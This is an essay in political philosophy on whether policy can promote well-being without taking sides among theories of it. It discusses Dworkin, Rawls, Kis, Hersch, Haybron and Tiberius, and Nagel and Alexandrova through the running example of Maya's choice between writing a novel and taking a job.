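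Dworkin thinks that the only comparison of this kind that bears on equality is how much people can *reasonably* regret. People can reasonably regret lacking normal health, or the share of resources to which they are entitled, but not lacking the lifespan of Methuselah. To apply this test, the community must already know what a fair share is, which is what equality of welfare was supposed to define. Suppose the community assumes that a fair share is an equal one. If Jill still has more to regret than Jack and the community gives her some of his money, Jack ends up with less than the share it assumed he was entitled to.

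Dworkin thinks theories that judge people's success by an objective standard face the same difficulty, because a sensible judge would also have to compare each life with what the person could have done with a fair share of resources. An objective-list theorist might avoid this by listing education, health and opportunities, which a community can provide directly, but would then be equalising resources and calling them welfare.

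Nicholas (1995), in *The Role of Welfare in an Egalitarian Metric*, objects that many of these arguments assume the resource view that Dworkin favours. The objection has some force against the argument from regret, since a defender of equal welfare needn't accept that regret is the right test. It has much less force against the arguments about enjoyment and relative success, which assume only that people rank these things differently.

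Dworkin separates what a person's "essential well-being" consists in from what a community should equalise, and he argues only about the second. He says the first question is sometimes profoundly important, but he leaves it open. Someone could believe that well-being consists in success in fulfilling certain preferences and still deny that justice requires equal success. A hedonist can therefore accept Dworkin's verdict on every case above without giving up hedonism.

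### From equal shares to the highest total

Most of the programmes in this dispute aim to raise welfare, and few aim to equalise it. The philosopher Richard Arneson, in *Dworkin versus equality of welfare*, calls equality of welfare a utilitarian version of egalitarianism. Its supporters can use the same measure of welfare as utilitarians and disagree with them only about whether to equalise the scores or maximise their sum. Does Dworkin's argument still hold when the goal is to maximise the sum?

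Suppose Maya has a brother, Leo. When Leo judges how well his life is going, he gives enjoyment a weight of 0.8 and achievement 0.2. Maya's weights are the other way round. The programme can afford one scheme, which will affect both of them equally. It can arrange shorter hours in undemanding jobs or pay for mentors who will push them hard.

| | Shorter hours | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each person's enjoyment | +4 | −1 |
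| Change in each person's achievement | −2 | +3 |
| Change in Leo's life by his own weights | +2.8 | −0.2 |
| Change in Maya's life by her own weights | −0.8 | +2.2 |

A programme that maximises enjoyment will choose the shorter hours, for a total gain of 8 points. It will record a benefit of 4 points for Maya, although her life has become worse by her own standards. A programme that maximises achievement will choose the mentors and make Leo's life slightly worse by his own standards. The core of the argument therefore still holds, because whichever good the programme maximises, it serves the sibling who puts more weight on that good.

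Maximising the sum of people's own assessments requires deciding how to scale each person's numbers, and the siblings' own weights don't determine that. In this example, both schemes score 2.0 if each sibling's weights add up to one. But if Maya cares twice as intensely as Leo about how her life goes, and her numbers should therefore be doubled, the mentors win by 4.2 to 1.2.

Other parts of Dworkin's case change or disappear if the aim is to maximise welfare rather than equalise it. A community that equalised overall success would give money to Jill, who is hard to impress. A community that maximised it would probably give the money to Jack, if an extra £1,000 would raise his opinion of his life more than hers. It would thus reward undemanding philosophies of life rather than demanding ones. Equal welfare also requires a larger income for someone who needs champagne to be as content as other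 people are with beer, while maximising tends to give him less, because each pound spent on him produces less contentment. The argument from regret no longer applies, because someone who only compares gains doesn't need a theory of fair shares.

A hedonist can also accept the result in the table, and say that Maya is mistaken about what is good for her and that the shorter hours do benefit her by 4 points. The example doesn't refute this, but it shows that the hedonist is relying on a view about what makes Maya's life good that Maya rejects.

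### Rawls on satisfaction and "bare persons"

Rawls arrives at the problem by asking how citizens could compare their situations in public when they argue about justice. His essay *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, in the collection that Sen and Williams edited, contrasts thinkers such as Plato, Aristotle and Aquinas, who hold that there is one good that all rational people would recognise, with liberals such as Locke and Kant, who hold that there are many conceptions of the good and no common scale for ranking them. Rawls thinks that utilitarians also believe in one rational good, satisfaction, although they seem liberal because they let people want whatever they like. They have described this good in subjective terms that suit a society whose members pursue very different ends.

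He develops the point with a formula adapted from the economist Kenneth Arrow:

w = u(x, y)

Here w is a person's overall well-being. x lists the person's circumstances, including possessions, rights and opportunities. y lists everything about the person that affects how well off they are, including their abilities, desires and final ends. For u to serve as a public standard, citizens must agree on how it ranks every combination of x and y. Besides agreeing that Maya would be better off with more money, they must agree on whether it is better to be Maya, with her ambition and unhappy hours, or Leo, with his comforts and lack of ambition. Rawls calls such an agreed ranking a shared highest-order preference.

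Because y is part of the formula, people can raise their scores by changing their circumstances or by changing themselves. Citizens who accepted the ranking would be ready to give up any loyalty, conviction or attachment whenever a different set would bring more satisfaction. Rawls calls them "bare persons" because they aren't committed to any conception of the good. Arrow was also uneasy about this. He wrote that reducing people to a list of qualities denies their individuality "in a deep sense", although he wasn't sure he could defend the thought.

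Rawls thinks real citizens are different. He imagines a society in which one group values gentleness and the contemplation of nature, while another enjoys risk and rivalry, and each regards the other's way of life with distaste or even contempt. The two groups could agree on principles of justice but not on a ranking of whole lives, because each would judge lives by its own ends.

An official can, it seems, use a measure without asking anybody to live by it. A citizen might accept survey scores as a rough guide for the health budget but refuse to give up her religion to improve her own score. So using a single measure needn't turn anyone into a bare person. But the programme still needs a common scale. When it has to choose between Maya and Leo, somebody must decide how much her devotion counts against his comfort, as the doubling of her numbers showed. And on Arrow's formula, a programme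 that can change people's desires as well as their circumstances has the same reason to do either.

### Distributing the means

Rawls proposes that citizens should compare their shares of *primary goods*, which are things they need in order to form and pursue almost any conception of the good. He lists the basic liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers of offices and positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. (The philosopher Sam Wren-Lewis has since adapted the idea to defend public policy on well-being.) In the notation above, the new standard is

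g = f(xᵢ, p)

where xᵢ is person *i*'s holding of primary goods and p is the same for everybody. The constant p stands for the features that all citizens share as free and equal members of society. Maya's ambition and Leo's tastes no longer appear anywhere. Rawls says that conceptions of the good that respect justice are all equally worthy, in the sense that "they are not evaluated at all from a social standpoint".

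A drawback of this is that equal incomes can leave people far apart in satisfaction, as when one person is happy with milk, bread and beans while another is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Rawls accepts this. He thinks people can adjust their ends to the share they can expect, and that it would be unfair to take money from those who have done so to compensate those who have not. In his view, citizens are jointly responsible for providing fair shares, and each is responsible for how they use their own.

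Dworkin's version gives everyone equal resources. He imagines an auction in which people with equal purchasing power bid for the available goods until nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. As *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) summarises his view, the result should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". Maya may end up poorer than Leo because she chose to write, but neither should do worse because they lack natural talent.

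Someone who adopts either proposal has stopped trying to measure well-being. That is fine for a legislature dividing income, but it does little to help an adviser who wants to know whether the novel is good for Maya. If the programme treated its clients' incomes as their well-being, it would again be using a measure that suits some of them better than others.

Arneson (1989) describes a difficulty for equal resources. Smith and Jones have similar tastes and abilities, but Smith has a severe disability and must spend most of his share on expensive crutches, while Jones can spend all of his on his aims. It seems forced to call them equal in any way worth caring about. Dworkin responds by counting Smith's physical powers among his resources rather than as part of the person. That answers the case, but it requires a judgement about which features of a body are deficits that call for compensation.

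Arneson would keep welfare as the measure but equalise people's opportunities for it. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, argues that this change meets much of Dworkin's critique. If a shopper buys his food at Fortnum's, a luxury grocer in London, because he can't be bothered to walk to a cheaper market, equality of welfare would oblige other people to pay for his laziness. Equal opportunity for welfare would not, since he had the chance to do as well as they did. Someone who needs kidney dialysis had no such chance and still has a claim. Cohen adds that equality of resources is unfair to people whose expensive tastes are due to bad luck. He thinks some of Dworkin's objections still apply to equal opportunity for welfare, and he would equalise access to "advantage", a broader measure that includes welfare.

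These replies support the case for equality more than the case for neutrality, because they explain when a low score gives someone a claim on other people but leave open what the score should measure. Cohen reports that Arneson takes welfare to be preference satisfaction. A community that equalised opportunities for welfare in this sense would still be judging Maya's prospects by a theory of well-being that hedonists and objective-list theorists reject.

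### Who gains from primary goods

The political philosopher János Kis (2002) argues in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that resources such as Rawls's primary goods are not neutral, even though anyone can use them. Rawls asks which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, social position or conception of the good. They can choose rationally only if they can assume that more primary goods will serve them better whatever their ends turn out to be. Kis thinks this assumption is false.

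His main example is a person who wants to live in a communal society, where people share overlapping claims to property, owe open-ended help to relatives and neighbours, and belong to groups they were born into. Rawls holds that citizens' self-respect depends on equal rights and on associations they join freely. The communalist thinks people should base their self-respect on belonging and tradition. The disagreement is ethical because it concerns what people may properly take pride in, not what happens to make them feel secure. Kis notes that Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz had already found an individualist bias in Rawls's list in 1973.

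In one of several defences of the list, the philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that anyone's conception of the good could be mistaken, so any rational person would want the freedom and the money to revise it later. Kis replies with the example of an ascetic who works hard and gives away everything beyond bare subsistence. The ascetic can admit that he might become a hedonist in old age, but if he saves money for that possibility, he betrays his present convictions. This is a good argument against saving, but it doesn't show that the ascetic would want a smaller income, since a larger one would let him give more away.

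Will Kymlicka, another defender, pointed out that communal ways of life are expensive only when other people freely decline to join them. Kis replies that people in a market society can choose only whether to join a commune surrounded by markets, which may be much less attractive than life in a wholly communal society. Markets can also spread without people choosing them. Each household might withdraw a little of its surplus from a system of mutual aid and sell it, expecting the others to keep the system going, until the system collapses and everybody has to depend on the market. Nobody wanted that outcome, so it is poor evidence of what people prefer.

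What this objection shows depends on the kind of neutrality at issue. If the complaint is that communalists find it harder to live as they wish under Rawls's institutions, it concerns neutrality of effect, which almost no policy achieves. Kis himself notes that Rawls rejects that standard. Rawls's defenders can say that neutrality of justification is enough, and they have a good case for most of the primary goods. They can justify protecting freedom of conscience and income on the grounds that people with very different aims need them, without ranking those aims. The social bases of self-respect are harder to defend in this way, at least if they consist in voluntary associations, because communalists object to the very reason given for protecting them.

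The rest of the list also depends on a moral premise. Rawls derives primary goods from a conception of citizens as free and equal persons with a fundamental interest in being able to form and revise their ends, not from a survey of what people want. Someone who thinks that people should never reconsider the faith they were born into may well reject that premise. In his later work, Rawls presented it as an idea already in the public culture of constitutional democracies, one that their citizens can share while disagreeing about how to live. Kis objects that the theory can then no longer show that constitutional democracy is better than its rivals.

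Dworkin is equally open about his premises. In *Sovereign Virtue*, where he reprinted the essay, he rests equality of resources on two principles: that it is equally important that every human life flourish, and that people are themselves responsible for deciding what a flourishing life would be for them and for living it. The principle of responsibility is a liberal one, and a religious authority that claims the right to define flourishing for its members would dispute it. So neither philosopher has found a value-free standard. But both can reasonably claim that their reasons leave most ways of life unranked, and they do this by not trying to say how well anyone's life is going. Kis reaches a similar compromise. He thinks that neutrality is incoherent as the foundation of a political theory, but that a liberal state should still accept a more modest neutrality as a constraint, once more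 basic principles have settled a good deal.

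## Attempts to promote well-being without choosing a theory

Maya's adviser can't set well-being aside, as Rawls and Dworkin do, because the programme exists to make its clients better off. Several philosophers have proposed ways to pursue that aim without deciding what well-being consists in. The adviser could treat Maya's choices as evidence of what is good for her, measure things that every major theory associates with well-being, improve her state of mind so that she can pursue whatever life she wants, or promote whatever she regards as good for her.

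The philosopher Gil Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, argues that no proposal of this kind can work. He thinks it would have to meet three requirements at once: give an account of well-being as a whole, not just a part such as health; usefully guide someone choosing between policies; and not rely on a substantive theory of well-being, one that states what well-being consists in, as hedonism does.

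The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova would dispute the first requirement, because she thinks that most decisions need only a notion of well-being suited to the context. Hersch agrees about most decisions, but points out that dividing a national budget between health, education and defence requires comparing their effects on people's lives overall. Maya's adviser faces the same problem on a small scale, because the choice between the novel and the job affects Maya's income, friendships, moods and sense of achievement all at once. Hersch treats the second requirement as a matter of degree. An account that ruled out only a few terrible policies would be little use, while one that always identified a single best policy might contain more value judgements than its users would be comfortable with.

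### Choices and other evidence

Hausman's proposal to treat preferences as evidence of well-being is meant to work "regardless of what theory of welfare one accepts", in words that Hersch quotes in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* (2015). On his account, choices are evidence of what is good for people only if three conditions hold:

1. They have true beliefs about the options open to them.
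2. They are competent judges of what benefits them.
3. They are aiming at their own benefit.

Maya's choice to keep writing is therefore weak evidence if she misunderstands what the job involves, or if she writes only to keep a promise to a dying teacher. Hausman relies on platitudes about well-being to check such conditions without a theory. One might be that people in a panic are poor judges of their own interests.

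Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, apply this thinking to cost-benefit analysis, which uses people's willingness to pay as evidence of their preferences. They accept that people often care about things other than their own welfare, and that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that somebody still has to show that self-interested preferences are a reliable enough gauge of well-being. That is hard to do without a theory, because although you can test a thermometer against a better one, hedonists and preference theorists disagree about what a better gauge of well-being would be.

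Hersch raises a different problem. Platitudes can support many measures besides choices, including survey answers about happiness, and these measures can conflict. Suppose Maya knows both lives well, is thinking only of herself and calmly chooses the novel, but her honest diary of her feelings suggests she would be happier in the job. The adviser has good reason to trust both kinds of evidence, and Hausman's account gives no way to choose between them. As a real example of such a conflict, Hersch cites research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on colonoscopy patients, whose memories of the procedure differed from the pain they had reported during it. In other cases, no available measure meets the conditions for trusting it, so the adviser has no evidence to rely on.

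This objection limits the evidential account but doesn't refute it. When Maya's choices and her diary point the same way, the adviser can act on them and leave the theory open. Hausman (2022), in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, doesn't seem to want much more than that. He accepts that behavioural economics has undermined simple deference to people's preferences, rejects Sugden's appeal to opportunities, and recommends "cautious use of preferences as indicators of well-being". This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help in the cases where the theories matter most.

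Taylor (2015), in *The markers of wellbeing*, tries to find a principled way to choose a wider range of evidence. The UK's statistical office was then using 41 measures of national well-being, and he worried that nobody could explain why it should use those 41 and not others. He defines a marker as something that, on every mainstream theory, either constitutes well-being, reliably produces it or reliably indicates it in individuals. Supporters of different theories can agree to measure health, for example. Many objective-list theorists think it is good in itself, hedonists value it because illness hurts, and preference theorists value it because illness frustrates people's plans.

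Taylor begins his list of markers with happiness and health, which he considers the most secure. He then adds life satisfaction, success in one's central goals, supportive relationships and personal development, partly because studies have found that they correlate with the markers already on it. Finally, he adds leisure, adequate income and rewarding employment, which brings the provisional list to nine.

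The novel would give Maya success in a central goal and develop her abilities. The job would probably give her happiness, leisure, income and rewarding employment. The job therefore provides four markers and the novel two, but this doesn't settle which life is better for her, because Taylor assigns no weights. The tally also counts some benefits twice, since he includes income and employment because they help people to obtain other markers. He accepts that his approach gives a less detailed picture than a single theory would, in exchange for broad agreement. He may well be right to do so for national statistics, since a government can publish nine figures without adding them up, but an adviser who has to recommend one life over another must weigh the markers against each other.

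Markers are also risky as targets. Taylor imagines a discovery that people who smile more have higher well-being, although smiling does not cause it. Counting smiles could then be useful in a survey, but a government that gave people drugs to stimulate their facial nerves would increase smiling without increasing well-being. To choose targets, a government needs to know which markers produce or constitute well-being and which merely accompany it, and theories of well-being disagree about that.

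### A good state of mind as a means

In *Well-Being as a Primary Good*, Wren-Lewis (2013) proposes treating psychological well-being as one of Rawls's primary goods. As Hersch describes the argument, the state should promote things like life satisfaction and good moods because people need them to pursue whatever conception of the good they hold. If Maya is depressed, the adviser can offer her treatment on the grounds that it would help her finish the novel or do well in the job, without having to say which would be better for her.

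Hersch thinks this fails the first requirement because it defends promoting only one part of well-being, though he adds that this is no criticism if Wren-Lewis never meant to offer a theory-free account of the whole. The proposal does have a clear advantage over the others, since it gives a reason to treat Maya's depression without ranking the lives open to her. But that reason supports giving people only as much psychological well-being as they need to pursue their aims. A programme that went on to maximise their good moods would need a further argument, which a hedonist could supply but Rawls could not.

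In later work, Wren-Lewis also treats psychological states as evidence of well-being more generally, because they tend to indicate it, people care about them, and they help people to think and stay motivated. He says that this doesn't require "a particular theory". Hersch takes that wording as a sign that Wren-Lewis is relying on some vague theory, but this seems hasty. If hedonists, preference theorists and objective-list theorists all accept that misery is usually a bad sign, an adviser can rely on that claim without choosing between their theories. Hersch's stronger objection is that this proposal, like Hausman's, gives the adviser no guidance when Maya's moods and choices conflict.

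### Following people's own view of their good

The proposal Hersch considers most promising is pragmatic subjectivism, which Haybron and Tiberius set out in *Well-Being Policy* (2015). They argue that a government should promote what the people affected see as good for them, "pleasure for hedonists, excellence for Aristotelians", whether or not well-being really depends on people's attitudes. A government that officially adopted a subjective theory would be telling some of its Aristotelian and Catholic citizens that they were wrong about their own good, which Haybron and Tiberius want it to avoid.

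Haybron and Tiberius want policy-makers to be guided by people's "personal welfare values", which are what people value as part of their own good. These differ from preferences, which can be fleeting, and from values that concern other people or the wider world. Suppose Maya believes only pleasure makes her life go well, but writes because she thinks literature needs her book. A theory that measures well-being by her strongest desire will favour the novel. An adviser who follows Haybron and Tiberius will conclude that the job would be better for her well-being, because her devotion to literature isn't a personal welfare value. If Maya believes achievement makes a life good, the same adviser will favour the novel.

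Hersch presents Haybron and Tiberius with a dilemma. On some matters, such as health and freedom from suffering, the major theories largely agree in practice and most people share the relevant values. A policy-maker who keeps to those matters could use any of the theories and reach the right verdict, so pragmatic subjectivism is redundant. On matters where the theories disagree, the proposal would be useful if it worked, but it needs a way to tell personal welfare values from other values, which Haybron and Tiberius leave for another occasion. It also needs some reason to trust people's welfare values. Haybron and Tiberius say that these values "tend not to be radically mistaken", and Hersch asks how anyone could know this without a standard of what is really good for people. If the standard is a theory of well-being, the account isn't theory-free. If the values can never be mistaken, pragmatic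 subjectivism becomes ordinary subjectivism, which objective-list theorists will reject.

Pragmatic subjectivism offers a different justification for policies even where the theories agree, which the first half of the dilemma overlooks. Two governments might fund the same pain clinic, one because it believes that hedonism is true and the other because its citizens want relief from pain and regard that as part of their good. An Aristotelian taxpayer has more reason to complain about the first government. This difference matters because neutrality of justification concerns the reasons for a policy.

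The second half is harder to answer, but the answer depends on why the government defers to its citizens. If it defers because they are usually right, it needs evidence of this. But Haybron and Tiberius also appeal to respect for persons, and a government can respect people's views about their own lives without knowing how often those views are correct. Hersch's demand for a standard does not apply to this reply, but an adviser who defers out of respect can no longer claim to be making Maya better off.

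Kwarciński (2019), in *On the Importance of the Philosophy of Well-being*, argues that pragmatic subjectivism isn't neutral, because telling policy-makers to focus on personal values makes it a substantive theory on the same level as preference theory. This seems mistaken, because Haybron and Tiberius make a claim about what policy should follow, and a Catholic who believes that God determines what is good for us can accept it. Kwarciński is more convincing when he says that policy-makers have their own standards, which they may use to evaluate and combine citizens' standards. Choosing between mentors and shorter hours for Maya and Leo required such a standard, because their own weights didn't settle how much her gains should count against his.

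An earlier version of the proposal shows how such standards can enter. In *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy*, Haybron and Tiberius (2012) acknowledge that there is no canonical way to determine what people value, and that the answer will sometimes be indeterminate. They still recommend that a government's headline measures include subjective well-being, because people value it so widely and deeply. This is reasonable for most citizens. But for an ascetic who cares nothing for moods or satisfaction, the main measure of his well-being would leave out what he regards as his good, only because most other people value something else.

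### Hersch's compromise

Hersch thinks that every account must give up one of the three requirements, so he gives up the last. He offers an "intermediate account", on which well-being consists of "endorsed veridical experiences". He claims only that policy-makers could use this account and that supporters of each major theory could find it acceptable, not that it is what well-being really is.

He borrows the method from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who divided a scientific research programme into a "hard core" that its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when they meet awkward evidence. In Newton's physics, the core was the laws of motion and gravity, while assumptions about the shapes of planets were part of the belt. A preference theorist who replaces actual desires with informed ones, after hearing about someone who craves a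 food he is allergic to, is likewise adjusting the belt. Hersch strips away the belts and keeps one requirement from each family of theories:

- *Experience*, from hedonism and similar theories. Only a person's experiences contribute to their well-being.
- *Endorsement*, from preference theories. Only things that the person approves of contribute to it.
- *Existence*, from objective-list theories. Only things that actually occur contribute to it.

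The third was the hardest to formulate. Hersch first considers requiring that a thing be objectively good for the person, but this is circular, since nobody would need a compromise if they knew what was objectively good for people. Requiring the exercise of human excellences would suit perfectionists, but it would leave out objective-list theorists who don't base their lists on human nature. Requiring only that a thing really happen rules out the experience machine and other illusions, and he takes the rejection of such illusions to be what these varied theories have in common.

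He illustrates the approach with three friends choosing a sport to watch. Amy likes basketball because it has a ball, Ben likes tennis because the players don't touch, and Casey likes relay racing because it is a team event. They settle on volleyball.

Four events in Maya's life show how the compromise differs from the theories behind it.

| Is this good for Maya? | Hedonism | Preference theory | Objective-list theory | Hersch's account |
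|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reader's letter shows her that the novel succeeded, and she is delighted | Yes | Yes | Yes, if achievement or pleasure is on the list | Yes |
| The novel succeeds, but she never learns of it | No | Yes, if she wanted it to | Yes, if achievement is on the list | No |
| She enjoys a television show but disowns the pleasure | Yes | No, if only her wishes for her life as a whole count | Yes, if pleasure is on the list | No |
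| She counts blades of grass as she wished to, without enjoying it | No | Yes | No, on most lists | Yes |

Hersch defends the second verdict with a similar case, in which a researcher's work makes a cure possible but she never finds out. He thinks it reasonable to say that this does nothing for her well-being. Many hedonists will agree, but the verdict excludes something that preference theorists and objective-list theorists each count as a benefit. The third verdict excludes something that hedonists count as a benefit, since they hold that the evening's pleasure was good for Maya whatever she thinks of it.

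The last row is worse for the compromise, because it counts as a benefit something that two of the three families would reject. Hedonists hold that only experiences contribute to well-being, but they also require those experiences to be pleasant. Objective-list theorists agree that knowledge must be real to be worth having, but they don't think that everything real is worth having. Each requirement is a condition that one family considers necessary, but Hersch treats the three together as sufficient. Volleyball satisfies the friends because each of them is happy with any game that has the right feature, whereas a hedonist isn't satisfied by just any experience.

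Preference theorists give up the least under Hersch's account. It keeps almost all of their requirement of approval, while hedonists lose the connection with pleasure and objective-list theorists have to accept that nothing is good for people unless they approve of it, which contradicts their central claim. Hersch acknowledges that his account hardly differs in substance from a "desired experience" theory described by Sumner, on which something benefits you if you desire it, it happens and you are aware of it. A programme that adopted Hersch's account would in effect be using a restricted preference theory. It would still need weights, since both the novel and the job would give Maya real experiences that she could endorse.

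Hersch leaves measurement to others, but speculates that the best measure would be an index with one component for each requirement. How the components are combined would matter a great deal. Someone in an experience machine who approves of life there might score 10 out of 10 for experience and for endorsement, but 0 for reality. Averaging the scores would give 6.7. Multiplying them would give zero, which is the right result on this account because life in the machine contains no well-being.

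### Who gets a veto

If all three conditions are required, any one family of theories can rule out a benefit that the others would count. This is not even-handed, because it treats counting a false benefit as a worse mistake than missing a real one. A finance ministry might reasonably accept that when spending taxpayers' money. A nursing home would find it harder to accept if a resident with advanced dementia clearly enjoys music but can no longer endorse anything in the sense the account requires. The home could instead promote whatever any of the theories counts as good, or give each theory a numerical weight, but these methods would also favour some theories over others.

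It also matters which theories get a veto. Hersch excludes welfare nihilism, the view that nothing is good or bad for anyone, because no account could satisfy both it and the other theories. That exclusion is fairly harmless, but he also groups perfectionists with other objective-list theorists, so they have no veto of their own. If they did, an evening of cheerful idleness that Maya fully endorsed would no longer count, because it develops none of her capacities. Hersch offers his compromise as a starting point and accepts that others might be better.

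Taylor faces the same question when he defines mainstream theories as those that have withstood long academic debate and that many people hold. He names five: hedonism, life-satisfaction theory, preference theory, objective-list theory and neo-Aristotelian theory, which is a form of perfectionism. The belief that a person's good consists in closeness to God has a longer history of scholarly debate than life-satisfaction theory, and probably more adherents. One could treat it as an objective-list theory with a single item. But if believers helped choose the markers, they might leave out leisure and rewarding employment, since some religious traditions regard comfort as a distraction.

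Pragmatic subjectivism handles this problem better because the citizens supply the theories, so nobody has to draw up a list of respectable ones. Suppose a client of the programme believes that living well means obeying the elders of her religious community. An adviser who thinks independence is good for people would hesitate to help her. Haybron and Tiberius would have the programme help her live as she believes she should. If she later began to doubt that belief, the programme would be guided by her doubts, even though the elders are sure they know better what is good for her.

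So respect for people's own views is neutral about what makes a life good, but not about who has the authority to decide. By Patten's definition, it can satisfy neutrality of justification if it is based on each person's authority over their own affairs and not on a belief that self-chosen lives are better. It is still a moral judgement, which the elders reject, but many others can accept it because it doesn't require them to give up their own theory of well-being. Some will have more cautious reasons than respect. Sunstein's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* argues from humility for a working presumption in favour of people's choices, which a hedonist who distrusts officials could also support.

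But a presumption can be overridden, and someone has to judge when. Suppose Maya refuses treatment for her depression because she believes that misery makes her a better writer and that nothing matters in her life except writing well. If the programme aims to respect her, the adviser can give her the facts and leave the decision to her. If it aims to raise her well-being as far as possible, the adviser has to consider whether she is wrong about what is good for her.

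## Whether a science of well-being can leave values out

Research might help the adviser with a decision like that. Psychologists and economists study how work, income and illness affect well-being, and many of them think it isn't their job to decide what well-being is. They can instead put an assumption about what it is after an "if". When a researcher writes "If well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes lower it", a hedonist can check the data and agree.

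### Nagel and the anaemic animal

The classic defence of this approach is *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961), by the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel. He points out that people use "value judgement" for two different things. A physiologist who examines an animal's blood and concludes that the animal is anaemic is *estimating* how far it fits a recognised type. This takes some judgement, because the normal red blood cell count varies with age and altitude, but it implies nothing about whether anaemia is bad. A physiologist who adds that anaemia is undesirable, because anaemic animals are less able to maintain themselves, is *appraising*. You can estimate without appraising, but you can't consistently deplore an animal's anaemia unless you can first establish that it is anaemic.

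Nagel knew that social scientists' words often both describe and evaluate. One of his opponents had argued that a strictly factual account of a concentration camp, written without the word "cruel", would be a bitter satire. Nagel accepts that "cruel" normally expresses disapproval, and that separating the description from the disapproval is often inconvenient, but he insists that it is possible. He thinks the same is true when physicists call a pump inefficient. He treats statements about means and ends in a similar way. Suppose a man needs a car and could borrow the money from a bank or from friends. It is true that a bank loan would pay for the car, however he feels about owing his friends a favour.

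The comparison with anaemia works for life satisfaction but not for well-being. Nagel defines an estimate as a judgement of how far something fits a "commonly recognized (and more or less clearly defined)" type. Physiologists broadly agree about what anaemia is, and a score on a life-satisfaction survey is clearly defined too. Hedonists and preference theorists, however, disagree about what well-being is. A researcher can therefore estimate Maya's life satisfaction, but can't estimate her well-being without accepting a theory of it or assuming one for the sake of argument.

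### Mixed claims

Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, gives a name to the statements that cause the trouble. A hypothesis is a *mixed claim* if and only if:

1. it is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation; and
2. the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement about the nature of that variable.

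"Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim, because anyone who tests it must first decide what counts as doing well.

Values also enter research in other ways, which Alexandrova sets aside. They can lead someone to study commuters, and they limit what researchers may do to them. When the evidence fits two explanations equally well, for example that commuting makes people miserable or that commuters were already unhappy, values can influence which one a researcher accepts. They can also affect how much evidence a researcher requires. Nagel describes a laboratory that tests a batch of medicine on a hundred guinea pigs, three of which fall gravely ill. Someone who thinks that poisoning patients is worse than scrapping a safe batch will reject the medicine on weaker evidence. At worst, values lead people to falsify data. Even a researcher who avoided all these influences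 would need a view about what is good for commuters to say that commuting lowers their well-being.

That view limits what the researcher can find. Alexandrova gives the example of a person who complains constantly but is doing well. Psychologists who use life-satisfaction questionnaires can't discover such a person, because a low rating *is* low well-being on their definition. Those who measure only pleasant and unpleasant feelings can't discover a tortured artist who is doing well, however eagerly she endorses her life. Maya could be that artist. Nobody has cheated in either case, since the effect of commuting or poverty on the score still has to be found from the data. But researchers can't discover that the complainer or the artist is doing well by collecting more data of the same kind.

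In *Values in science*, Peters (2020) doubts that this is a special problem. Scientists who define well-being as life satisfaction have chosen to study one phenomenon rather than another, and philosophers have long accepted that values guide such choices. Alexandrova anticipates this objection and argues that people can have moral reasons to study well-being without making mixed claims. Peters answers that this shows only that some agenda-setting values don't produce mixed claims, which leaves open whether every mixed claim rests on values of that kind.

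Two researchers could study the same phenomenon, perhaps for the same reasons, and get the same numbers, but one might call her paper "Commuting and life satisfaction" and the other might call his "Commuting and well-being". Only the second would have said something that a hedonist must dispute, so Alexandrova seems right that a mixed claim involves more than a choice of topic. The example also supports Peters in one respect, because the second researcher could remove the extra element by changing his title.

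### What goes after the "if"

Nagel's followers would turn every mixed claim into a conditional in this way. Alexandrova thinks this only moves the value judgement, because someone must still decide which definition to put after the "if". She considers three ways they might decide.

Researchers could define well-being the way the community they study does. Alexandrova objects that people within one community disagree, and that any method of settling their disagreement is normative. Peters suggests using the majority's view, or reporting how many people hold each view. Reporting the numbers keeps the researchers' own values out, but they still have to decide which view to spend their grant on.

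Researchers can't avoid choosing among theories of well-being by studying them all. Besides pleasure, life satisfaction and flourishing, there are traditions on which well-being is knowledge of God or a meditative state, and nobody can test every theory. Alexandrova concludes that researchers must judge which theories are plausible. Peters replies that they might pick a definition simply because nobody has studied it yet, which is a scientific reason. That could justify a single study, but it can't explain which definitions the field as a whole studies. Nobody has studied how commuting affects well-being defined as the number of hats a person owns, because the definition is silly. Peters's better reply is that Nagel always allowed values to guide what scientists study, so Nagel can allow them to guide this choice too.

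Finally, researchers could leave definitions to philosophers or elected officials. Alexandrova objects that researchers would still have to make value judgements later. Economists who work with preferences need to separate "clean" ones from the rest, and definitions of child well-being refer to "healthy" parental involvement. A psychologist who sees divorce only as a loss may stop after measuring the shock and loneliness that follow it, while one who sees it as a transformation will want to know how people are coping long afterwards. A laboratory could employ an ethicist to make these decisions, but Alexandrova thinks this would waste what scientists have learned about values from facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, believe attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they know what happens to orphans in institutions.

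Peters answers the charge of waste well by arguing that philosophers and officials who ignored what psychologists know about orphans would be doing their own job badly. The recurring value judgements are harder to deal with. In principle, a researcher could put every such decision after the "if", but the sentence would soon be unreadable and would still leave some out. Nagel thought that stating all one's value assumptions "verges on being a counsel of perfection", because people are unaware of many of them, and he relied on criticism from other scientists to expose the rest over time. *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* offers a test that would shorten the list, under which a choice in measurement is value-laden only if the evidence doesn't force it and it has morally significant consequences. Choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit fails the second condition, while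 deciding when to stop following divorced couples probably meets both.

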